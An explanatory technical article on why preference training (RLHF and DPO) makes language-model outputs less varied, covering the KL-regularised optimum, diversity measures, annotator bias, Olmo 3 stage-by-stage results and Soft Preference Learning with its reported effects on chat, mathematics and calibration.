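# Entropy terms and diversity-oriented preference pairs in RLHF and DPO, and their side effects

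## How preference training works and why outputs become more alike

Preference training is a late stage in building a chatbot, in which developers adjust a language model to give the kind of answers people prefer. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training makes models much more useful, but it usually also makes their answers more alike. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) includes three stories that a model wrote from the opening words "Without a goodbye", and in all three a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. Researchers use the term mode collapse when a model's outputs concentrate on a few answers even though many would be acceptable. In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution.

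Some remedies change preference training itself. One adds a weighted entropy term to the quantity that training maximises, where entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Another changes only the data, in which researchers pair two acceptable answers and mark the less common one as the winner. Either change can have side effects, such as altering the length and quality of answers or the model's refusal of harmful requests. Preference training is based on a simple statistical model of choice.

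### From choices to a trained model

The raw material is the preference pair: two answers to one prompt, of which an annotator has marked one as chosen and the other as rejected. To turn many such marks into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that the annotator picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

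σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model, a second network that outputs one number per answer, so that the formula gives high probability to the choices annotators actually made. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts probability towards the answers with higher scores. Without a brake, this would push the model towards strange text that exploits flaws in the reward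 model. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler), which grows as the trained model π moves away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood before preference training:

J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for diverging from the reference model. The penalty already includes the trained model's entropy, since it equals the cross-entropy with the reference model minus that entropy.

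The best possible model under this objective has an exact form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. For a given prompt, J(π) equals β log Z(x) minus β times the KL distance between π and π_opt. That distance reaches its minimum, zero, only when the two coincide, so π_opt alone maximizes J(π). RLHF in this form therefore trains towards a fixed target, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) stress in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. The variety of a perfectly trained model's outputs depends only on the reference model, the rewards and β. Because of the exponential, β has a very large effect. A reward lead of 1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

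Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches for the same target without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Solve the formula above for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains needs only two language models. DPO treats the first part, with the model in training in place of π_opt, as the score of a single answer. This is the implicit reward:

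r̂(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The DPO loss for one preference pair is then

−log σ( r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected) ),

and training lowers its average over all pairs. In the words of Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, DPO "directly fits a policy within this implicit-reward class", a policy being a language model regarded as a chooser of outputs.

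When training starts, π equals π_ref, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards become +0.069 and −0.069, but the loss falls only to 0.626, so training still pushes strongly in the same direction. The loss depends only on the two answers in the pair.

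Neither procedure rewards variety across answers, because the reward applies to one answer at a time. An annotator who compares two jokes does not know which joke the model told the previous user. If one joke is slightly better than the rest, the model loses no expected reward by telling it every time.

### Entropy, and why it is not variety of meaning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. Token entropy measures how evenly it spreads that probability:

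H_token = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

Sequence entropy applies the same formula to whole answers:

H_seq(x) = −Σ_y π(y | x) · log π(y | x)

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if one option has all the probability and log n if n options are equally likely. Sequence entropy equals the sum of the token entropies along an answer, averaged over the answers the model would write, so it is higher for long answers than for short ones at the same entropy per token. Because there are too many possible answers to list, researchers estimate sequence entropy by sampling answers and averaging −log π(y | x).

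A model can have high token entropy and still give monotonous answers. OpenAI researchers once over-optimized a GPT model for a positive-sentiment reward, and its stories then ended in a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model may still have many possible words to choose from at each step. For this kind of reason, *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's token predictions from variety in its finished outputs, and reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

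Sequence entropy is a limited measure of diversity because it treats any two different strings as equally different. Suppose one model completes a sentence about an elephant with "big" half the time and "large" half the time. Another model, asked to recommend a combat sport, says "boxing" half the time and "judo" half the time. Both have an entropy of −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 0.693 nats, even though only the second model's answers differ in meaning.

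Post-training can make a model's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used a set of story prompts to compare the open model Olmo 3 7B before and after post-training. For the version that reasons before it answers, a score for variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

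Researchers therefore use several measures besides entropy. The simplest count unique words, or unique runs of a few words, in a set of answers. Raw counts favour short answers, so *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that corrects for length, as do Karouzos and colleagues. Self-BLEU compares each answer with the others in its set, using a machine translation score based on how many word runs a text shares with a reference. A high value means the answers are alike. Both measures depend only on wording, so synonyms raise apparent variety, and two opposed recommendations in the same sentence template look nearly identical.

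Embedding distance comes closer to measuring meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a vector, and the measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between vectors. The result depends on which features that network has learned to represent. The average also doesn't show how the answers are grouped. Sixteen answers in two tight, unrelated groups of eight have a mean distance of about 0.53, and sixteen answers that all differ moderately from one another might have the same mean. The Vendi score, a related measure, uses the same similarities to estimate an effective number of dissimilar answers, from 1 for identical answers up to the size of the set. Another approach uses a classifier to check whether one answer implies or contradicts another. It detects logical differences, but a model that contradicts itself by mistake also scores well.

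The benchmark NoveltyBench reports distinct_k, the number of meaningfully different answers among k samples. This is the easiest of the measures to interpret, and it would give the elephant model a 1 and the sports model a 2. The count depends on the rule for deciding when two answers are the same. It also ignores proportions, so fifteen copies of one answer and one copy of another score 2, the same as an even split. None of these measures penalises nonsense on its own.

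Skobelev and colleagues measure whether a model has the right amount of variety by comparing it with a target population, such as people who answered a survey. They divide the probability that two independent model answers to a prompt match by the same probability for the population. A ratio above 1 means too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means too much. This doesn't work for poems, which have no such target.

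### How the observation arose

People suspected that RLHF made outputs more alike before anyone had measured the effect well. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, reported that OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 favoured 97 when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, and linked such behaviour to RLHF. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples rather than training it with RLHF, but people continued to associate RLHF with mode collapse.

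In 2023 other researchers tried the prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and the preference for 97 did not recur. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. The researchers noted, however, that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published soon afterwards, showed a loss of calibration after RLHF. Critics replied that next-token entropy was the wrong measure because users were complaining that whole texts were too similar. *Generative AI mode collapse*, for example, lists refusing to write unrhymed poetry as a symptom of mode collapse. A few prompts about random numbers could hardly settle this disagreement.

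Kirk and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of output diversity before and after RLHF. They trained LLaMA 7B, now several generations old, to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF with β at 0.05. They drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike than after fine-tuning alone, both in wording and in embedding distance, but diversity measured with a classifier for implication and contradiction did not differ meaningfully. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. The team considered this the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style regardless of the input.

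Kirk and colleagues also tested the models on a second task, following general instructions. Initial tests showed no meaningful difference in variety between the RLHF model and the fine-tuned one, but they suspected this was because their measures had been designed for short texts. In another experiment, they used no reinforcement learning and had the reward model pick the best of 16 samples from the fine-tuned model. Across different posts, the selected samples were at least as varied in wording and embeddings as the fine-tuned model's ordinary output. The reward model alone therefore cannot account for the drift towards one style.

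### Does the objective itself demand sameness?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that much of the narrowing is what the RLHF objective asks for. Take the logarithm of the odds between two answers at the optimum, and Z(x) cancels:

log( π_opt(y₁) / π_opt(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β

If the reference model assigns two answers equal probability, their relative probability under the optimal policy depends only on the difference in their rewards and on β. With β at 0.001, reportedly a common value, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10^43 times more likely. No annotator could defend so fine a distinction between two jokes, yet the optimal policy would almost always choose the higher-reward joke over the other.

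If the rewards are exactly equal, the last term vanishes and the odds stay as they were in the reference model, for any β. If the reference model writes one good answer fifteen times as often as another, RLHF at its optimum keeps that ratio, even if β is lowered. The title of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* suggests a stronger effect than this case shows, since the objective here only preserves an existing imbalance. The claim in the paper's ICLR 2026 abstract is also weaker than the title, namely that common settings "tend to" specify concentrated targets.

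Between these extremes, changing β can switch which answer the optimal policy favors. In one of their simulations, the better of two good answers has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95 under the reference model, and the other has reward 0.75 and log-probability −4.05. The optimal policy gives them equal probability at β = 0.25 / 1.90, or about 0.132. At β = 0.05, the rarer, better answer gets about 96% of their combined probability.

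To test this diagnosis, GX-Chen and colleagues changed only the reward. For every answer y above a quality threshold, they replaced the reward with R(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ), where z is one fixed good answer. In the formula for π_opt, the reference probability of y then cancels, so all good answers become equally likely at the optimum. Language models and models of chemical structures trained this way improved in both quality and variety. These results support the mathematics but do not establish how much of the sameness in an ordinary chatbot comes from this source.

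A more radical version of the argument is that the reward term alone makes outputs more alike. Average reward is the sum of the answers' rewards weighted by their probabilities, so it is highest when all the probability is on the top answer. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the KL penalty is therefore a counterweight that "merely opposes this pressure" and needs careful tuning. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse in the strict sense that the optimum gives every answer some probability if the reference model does. Both claims are correct, because an answer with odds of one in 10^43 still has a probability above zero, even though no user will ever see it.

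A more serious problem for this argument is that real training stops short of the optimum, so π_opt does not reliably predict the result of a particular training run. By the formula, a heavier KL penalty should keep the model closer to the fine-tuned one and so preserve more of its variety. But when Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty, quality fell, as expected, and so did the variety of summaries for a single post.

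### Annotators' taste for familiar text

The formula makes small reward differences matter enormously, and Zhang and colleagues offer a reason why answers of equal merit would get unequal rewards. People tend to prefer text that is familiar, fluent and easy to predict; psychologists have documented such effects for decades. If annotators share this taste, it enters the reward model. Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

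r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + noise,

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and the log-probability under a pretrained model stands in for familiarity. Substituting this into the optimum gives

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp( r_true(x, y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, and raising probabilities to a power above 1 shifts probability toward the likeliest answers. For example, if three equally useful answers have reference probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, γ = 2 changes them to about 78%, 20% and 2%. As γ grows, the first answer's probability approaches 100%.

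To check that α is positive, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score. Within these pairs, the answer to which a pretrained model gave a higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

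The sign of the effect looks secure, but its interpretation is less certain. Two equally correct answers may not be equally useful, and the more predictable one may simply be clearer, in which case the raters were rewarding quality. The estimate of 0.57 also can't be inserted into the formula for γ, because it comes from log-probabilities per token, while the formula uses those of whole answers.

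In the same work, Zhang and colleagues measured the embedding distance between poem continuations from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models at each stage of training. The base model scored 45.4%. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. When the prompt asked for five poems along with their probabilities, the score stayed around 30% at every stage, so the model had evidently kept some of the lost variety through preference training.

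A preference for familiar text can explain at most part of this loss. The model had lost 34.6 points by the end of DPO, but it lost 24.6 of them during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference pairs or reward model.

### The stage at which variety disappears

Karouzos and colleagues investigated which training stages reduce the diversity of a model's answers. Olmo 3 suits this question because its developers released the model after every stage, along with the data. The developers built two versions from the same base model: Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. A third group, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 such models on 15 tasks, and removed the reasoning before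 comparing the answers. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

DPO removed 23 points of variety from Instruct but only 4 from Think, which had little variety left by that stage. Think had been fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two other models, whereas Instruct's fine-tuning data came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines when variety disappears.

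Differences in training confound this comparison. Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, so its smaller loss of variety at that stage is partly a recovery. The DPO data also differed. The last two columns don't test the RLHF objective, because the reinforcement learning here used automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty. If anything, the RL-Zero models count against the view that maximising expected reward must quickly narrow a model, since they were trained to maximise reward without any penalty and kept 93% of their variety. But they also learned much less, solving between 50% and 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

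Supervised fine-tuning need not make a model's outputs less varied. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the probability of two answers coinciding differs between the model and its target by at most √KL(p ‖ q), where p is the target distribution and q the model. A model that has learned its data well therefore cannot be much less varied than the data. Skobelev and colleagues also fine-tuned four models of 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the four started out too uniform, with coincidence ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than the human solutions, and training reduced their variety. If supervised fine-tuning copies the spread of its examples, one would expect Think to lose much of its variety when trained on examples from two teachers.

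The explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the loss. Narrow examples reduce variety before preference training begins. When two responses are equally good, annotators then favour the more familiar one, and the exponential in π_opt magnifies the difference. The amount of variety lost during preference training therefore differs between models, which complicates attempts to intervene at that stage.

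Karouzos and colleagues also note that some of the lost variety was not worth having, since a base model that gets half its sums wrong produces many different answers. They therefore measured how much of the narrowing remained among correct answers only, using six tasks with checkable answers. It was 83% in a test of instructions with strict format rules, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% in one programming test and less than 10% in the other, where nearly all of the lost variety had consisted of mistakes. Stories can't be checked for correctness in this way. Both Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety on the story prompts, and a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

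## Soft Preference Learning: a separate weight for entropy

The KL penalty has a single coefficient, β, which sets both how much training rewards the model for entropy and how much it penalises answers to which the reference model gives low probability. A developer who raises β to keep more variety therefore also holds the model closer to its starting point, and loses some of the benefit of preference training. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes Soft Preference Learning (SPL), which gives each effect its own coefficient. H-DPO splits the penalty in the same way. *Soft Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a different method, despite the similar name.

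### Two terms in place of one

Written out, the penalty is

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

H(π) is the sequence entropy of the trained model. H(π, π_ref) = −Σ_y π(y | x) · log π_ref(y | x) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model writes answers that are improbable under the reference model. SPL replaces the first β with a new coefficient α:

J_SPL(π) = average reward + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref)

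Here α is the weight on entropy and is unrelated to the familiarity coefficient in Zhang and colleagues' reward formula. When α equals β, the entropy ratio α/β is 1 and the objective is the same as in ordinary RLHF. A higher ratio favours variety.

The optimum follows by the same argument as before. J_SPL equals α log Z(x) minus α times the KL distance between π and

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) · exp( r(x, y) / α ) / Z(x),

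so this distribution alone maximises it. Compared with RLHF, the formula divides the reward by α instead of β and raises the reference probability to the power β/α. If α is larger than β, this power is below 1 and flattens the imbalances of the reference model. Where RLHF would preserve a ratio of 15 to 1 between two equally good answers, SPL with an entropy ratio of 2 reduces it to the square root of 15, or about 3.9 to 1.

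As with DPO, one can solve this formula for the reward and train on preference pairs directly. The loss for one pair is

−log σ( α · log( π(chosen) / π(rejected) ) − β · log( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ) ).

SPL needs the same data and the same two models as DPO, but it weights the pairs differently from the first step. Under DPO, every pair starts with a loss of 0.693. Suppose α = 0.2, β = 0.1, and the reference model's log-probabilities for the two answers differ by 10, as they easily can with answers of a hundred tokens or more. Under SPL, the loss then starts at 1.31 if annotators chose the less probable answer and at 0.31 if they chose the more probable one. The gradient with respect to the model's log-probabilities is about 2.7 times as large for the first pair as for the second, so SPL initially learns most from pairs in which annotators preferred the less predictable answer.

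### From 80% of raters to a million to one

Slocum and colleagues explain the effect of α through disagreement between raters. Suppose that a share p of the raters prefers one of two answers. A reward model that fits their choices exactly gives that answer a reward lead of log( p / (1 − p) ). Inserting this into the optimum gives

π_opt(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p(y)^(1/α),

where p(y) is the share of raters who prefer y.

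If 80% of a population prefers the first of two answers and 20% prefers the second, the population's odds are 4 to 1. Ordinary RLHF and DPO set α equal to β. If both are 0.1 and the reference model gives the two answers the same probability, the trained model's odds are 4¹⁰ to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1, so the minority's answer appears about once in a million samples. With α = 0.2 the odds are 4⁵ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and with α = 1 they are 4 to 1 again. Slocum and colleagues call this last case proportional representation, because the model gives each answer in proportion to its support. They note that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With α = β = 0.01, the odds would be 4¹⁰⁰ to 1.

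The calculation extends to longer lists of answers if p(y) is the share of people who like y best. It assumes that a single reward scale can describe the population's choices, which rules out circular preferences. In one example, Slocum and colleagues ask how best to reduce income inequality, with imagined support of 55% for a higher minimum wage, 20% for education and training, 15% for a universal basic income and 10% for tax cuts. With a neutral reference model, the trained model gives the minimum-wage answer over 99.99% of the time at α = 0.1, 99.2% at α = 0.2 and 55% at α = 1.

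Proportional representation is exact only if the reference model is neutral or β is zero. Two long answers can easily differ by 20 in log-probability under the reference model. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a difference of 20 in favour of the majority's answer multiplies its odds by e², or 7.4, and turns 4 to 1 into about 30 to 1. The calculation also requires the share p, but most preference pairs have only one label, so a model can learn that one person in five would have chosen otherwise only by generalising across many similar pairs.

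The KL penalty works against concentration, as *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* points out, so it can't cause the loss of diversity that Slocum and colleagues attribute to it. Their underlying objection is that the penalty's entropy part is too weak at the usual β, and that a developer can't strengthen that part alone.

### A temperature for whole answers

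Most users who want more varied output raise the temperature when they sample from a trained model. At each position, sampling at temperature t raises each token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

For the same rewards and β, SPL's optimum is the DPO optimum raised to the power β/α and normalized once over all possible answers. The entropy ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature for whole answers. Raising probabilities to a positive power preserves their order, so the most likely answer under DPO is also the most likely under SPL. Token temperature does not guarantee this, because it normalizes at every position.

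To see the difference, suppose a model names an animal in two tokens. The first token is "red" 60% of the time and "blue" 40% of the time. After "red", the model picks "fox" 50% of the time and each of fifty rarer words 1% of the time. After "blue", it picks "whale" 70% of the time and "jay" 30% of the time. The table shows how often each answer appears.

| Answer | Original model | Token temperature 2 | Whole-answer temperature 2 |
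|---|---|---|---|
| red fox | 30% | 7% | 10.3% |
| blue whale | 28% | 27% | 10.0% |
| blue jay | 12% | 18% | 6.5% |
| the fifty rarer answers together | 30% | 48% | 73% |

"Red fox" stays first under whole-answer temperature but falls to third under token temperature, because there are fifty alternatives to "fox" after "red" and only one alternative to "whale" after "blue".

The last row is less favourable to SPL because whole-answer temperature, although it keeps the order of individual answers, gives the fifty rare answers even more total probability than token temperature does. In ordinary text, improbable strings, most of them garbled, vastly outnumber good ones. The preserved ranking therefore can't by itself explain why SPL models' text stays readable. A more likely explanation is that the DPO-style loss only compares answers in the dataset, nearly all of which are readable, so training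 doesn't reward the model for moving probability to gibberish, whereas a literal entropy bonus would.

Raising the token temperature quickly produces gibberish. Suppose that at some position one sensible token has 99% of the probability and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the other 1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the unsuitable tokens' combined share rises to 34%. Slocum and colleagues asked models for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. Both stories they print from the DPO model have a Dr. Amelia caring for her father. At a token temperature of 1.4, one of the stories turned into a string of word fragments and code. The SPL model with an entropy ratio of 2 wrote about a Dr. Alanna whose mother has cancer and a Dr. Emma Hughes whose sister lies unconscious. Both stories are readable, though the second mentions someone called Brenden without explanation.

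### Variety and quality in chat

For their main comparison, Slocum and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, an open model from 2023, and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices that the AI company Anthropic collected to make assistants helpful and harmless. They trained small add-on matrices (LoRA) for 5,000 steps of 8 pairs each. They set β to 0.1 and tested entropy ratios of 1 (which is DPO), 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2, 4 and 11. At this β, a ratio of 11 means α = 1.1, slightly beyond proportional representation.

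They compared these models with the DPO model sampled at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5. They also tried higher temperatures with filters that remove unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, and min-p drops every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

Slocum and colleagues measured quality in three ways. The first was the win rate against an older GPT-4 model on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical requests, with GPT-4o mini as judge. The second was the average score from a separate reward model fitted to HH-RLHF, and the third was the cross-entropy with the reference model. To measure variety, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 held-out prompts, measured embedding distance, and had GPT-4o mini rate how far the answers disagreed logically and how much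 their content differed.

Pairing each quality measure with each variety measure gives nine comparisons. SPL offered a better trade-off than plain token temperature in all nine, and it also beat every filter in six. Slocum and colleagues present these results as curves and give no figures for the size of the gaps. SPL's quality also fell eventually as α rose, but its output never became mostly nonsense, even at a ratio of 11. The content ratings are flawed at the extremes because the judge often rated low-quality text as less diverse.

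Despite its advantage over token temperature, the entropy ratio is harder to adjust. Each ratio in this experiment required its own training run, whereas a user can change the temperature with every request. The measures also don't include answer length. Longer answers usually have lower probability, so a loss that gives extra weight to improbable winning answers could easily make a model wordier.

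In another experiment, the models wrote 32 open-ended responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, and GPT-4o mini rated each response from strong disagreement to strong agreement. For the median statement, responses from SPL with a ratio of 2 were about as spread out as those from DPO at a token temperature of 1.4, and both were more spread out than those from ordinary DPO. The SPL responses were more coherent, but not necessarily accurate. One supports its view of social class with a nearly meaningless quotation that it attributes, with a page number, to Frantz Fanon.

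This experiment shows more variation in political stance, but it doesn't test proportional representation, which would require a comparison with the opinions of a real population. Under the formula, a ratio of 2 at β = 0.1 should still favour an 80% majority by 1,024 to 1. The visible change at this setting suggests that neither the DPO model nor the SPL model was close to its theoretical optimum.

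### Repeated attempts at mathematics

Variety can also help when only one answer is right, if the model can make many attempts and there is a way to recognise a correct solution. Slocum and colleagues describe a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinates. A model that nearly always tries a classical proof will probably fail even after many attempts.

Slocum and colleagues began with a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B model and trained it with DPO or SPL on UltraFeedback, a large set of preference pairs on chat and reasoning tasks. They then sampled 128 solutions to each of 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 200 harder problems from MATH. They classed a GSM8K problem as easy if another Mistral model had solved it within 4 attempts, and as hard if that model had needed more than 64. For MATH, they used the dataset's own difficulty levels. The table gives the percentage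 of problems with at least one correct solution.

| Problems | Attempts | DPO | DPO, token temperature 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.1 | SPL, ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, easy | 1 | 34.2 | 26.4 | 24.3 | 21.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| GSM8K, hard | 128 | 48.8 | 54.1 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| MATH, easy | 1 | 22.5 | 17.0 | 18.0 | 15.1 |
| MATH, hard | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
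| MATH, hard | 128 | 28.0 | 30.6 | 29.2 | 31.9 |

With 128 attempts at the hard problems, the better SPL setting beat DPO by about 10 points on GSM8K and 4 on MATH. On hard GSM8K problems, SPL needed 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. One reason is that 30% to 40% of DPO's 128 solutions were duplicates. SPL produced 17% more distinct solutions on GSM8K and 10% more on MATH.

The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is now the chance of success in one attempt. If variety raises p on a hard problem from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance of solving it within 128 attempts rises from 12% to 47%. If variety lowers p on an easy problem from 34% to 24%, the model will still almost certainly solve it within 128 attempts. Slocum and colleagues point out that the best temperature for any single problem is the same at every N. Across a mix of problems, higher temperatures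 become more attractive as N grows because the gains on hard problems then outweigh the losses on easy ones.

A user who samples only one answer gets the drawbacks of Soft Preference Learning without its benefits. On easy GSM8K problems, a ratio of just 1.1 lowered first-attempt accuracy from 34.2% to 24.3%. On medium-difficulty problems, DPO did better than Soft Preference Learning at every number of attempts in both datasets.

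The gains on hard problems also depend on choosing the right ratio. SPL did best at a ratio of 1.1 on GSM8K and 1.2 on MATH, and at 1.2 it did worse than ordinary DPO on GSM8K. The groups contain few problems, so a difference of a point or two may reflect very few of them. When Slocum and colleagues added min-p filtering to both methods, DPO did better on hard GSM8K problems and SPL did better on hard MATH problems. At moderate temperatures, then, a simple sampling filter gives much of the same benefit without retraining.

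### Confidence on multiple-choice questions

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. According to the formula, ordinary preference training should make models overconfident, because it turns a modest preference into near certainty. Slocum and colleagues tested this on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects. They used models trained as in the mathematics experiment and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D with the correct answers. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome.

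The DPO model was worse calibrated than the fine-tuned model it started from. Calibration error fell as the entropy ratio rose, and SPL was soon better calibrated than the fine-tuned model too. Accuracy stayed about the same, and at ratios slightly above 1 it was a little higher than DPO's.

Calibration on multiple-choice questions is the least distinctive of SPL's benefits. The whole answer is a single letter, so a temperature for answers is almost the same as a temperature for tokens, and Slocum and colleagues say that token temperature works well for such questions. The theory of proportional representation is also about agreement with the raters, which is different from calibration towards the truth. If 20% of raters prefer a false answer, a model that represents them proportionally gives that answer 20% of the time.

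### Other divergences, and a test by another team

Another way to loosen the KL penalty is to replace it with a different measure of distance. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) generalised DPO in this way. The standard penalty, reverse KL, is large when the trained model gives probability to answers that the reference model would hardly ever write. Forward KL is large when the trained model gives little probability to answers that the reference model does write, so it seems better suited to preserving variety. In their appendix, Slocum and colleagues compared SPL with seven penalties ranging from reverse to forward KL, again on HH-RLHF. They did not go past forward KL because penalties beyond it produced incoherent text. They describe SPL as always competitive or better, but again publish only curves.

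Theory also suggests that forward KL weakens the concentration without removing it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how reinforcement learning narrows a model's problem-solving strategies, derives an upper limit on the total probability of all strategies except the best one. The limit is β times those strategies' total probability under the reference model, divided by the smallest reward gap. In the 80/20 example, with β = 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the minority's answer can have a probability of at most 3.6%, which is far above one in a million but still far below 20%.

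Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested SPL as a baseline for their own methods in *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They trained four instruction-following models on UltraFeedback and sampled 16 answers to each question in MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. They measured diversity by averaging scores for wording, meaning and sentence structure, and used GPT-4o to score quality. They call their standard baseline RLHF, but they trained it offline on preference pairs, as in DPO, with β = 0.01.

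One of their own methods, QEMPO-KL, aims to maximise entropy while keeping quality and the KL distance within limits. This is a different starting problem from SPL's, but the resulting loss for preference pairs is the SPL loss in different notation. They set α to 0.014 and β to 0.01, an entropy ratio of 1.4. Their results therefore include two versions of SPL, one under its own name with an unstated α and one with a known ratio. Each cell gives variety first and quality second.

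| Model | Before training | DPO | SPL, α not stated | QEMPO-KL (ratio 1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.3 / 6.00 | 40.4 / 6.30 | 42.7 / 6.29 | 42.5 / 6.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 41.3 / 5.32 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 44.1 / 5.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.3 / 7.78 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 38.3 / 7.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5 / 7.67 | 38.0 / 7.80 | 37.2 / 6.71 | 39.7 / 7.31 |

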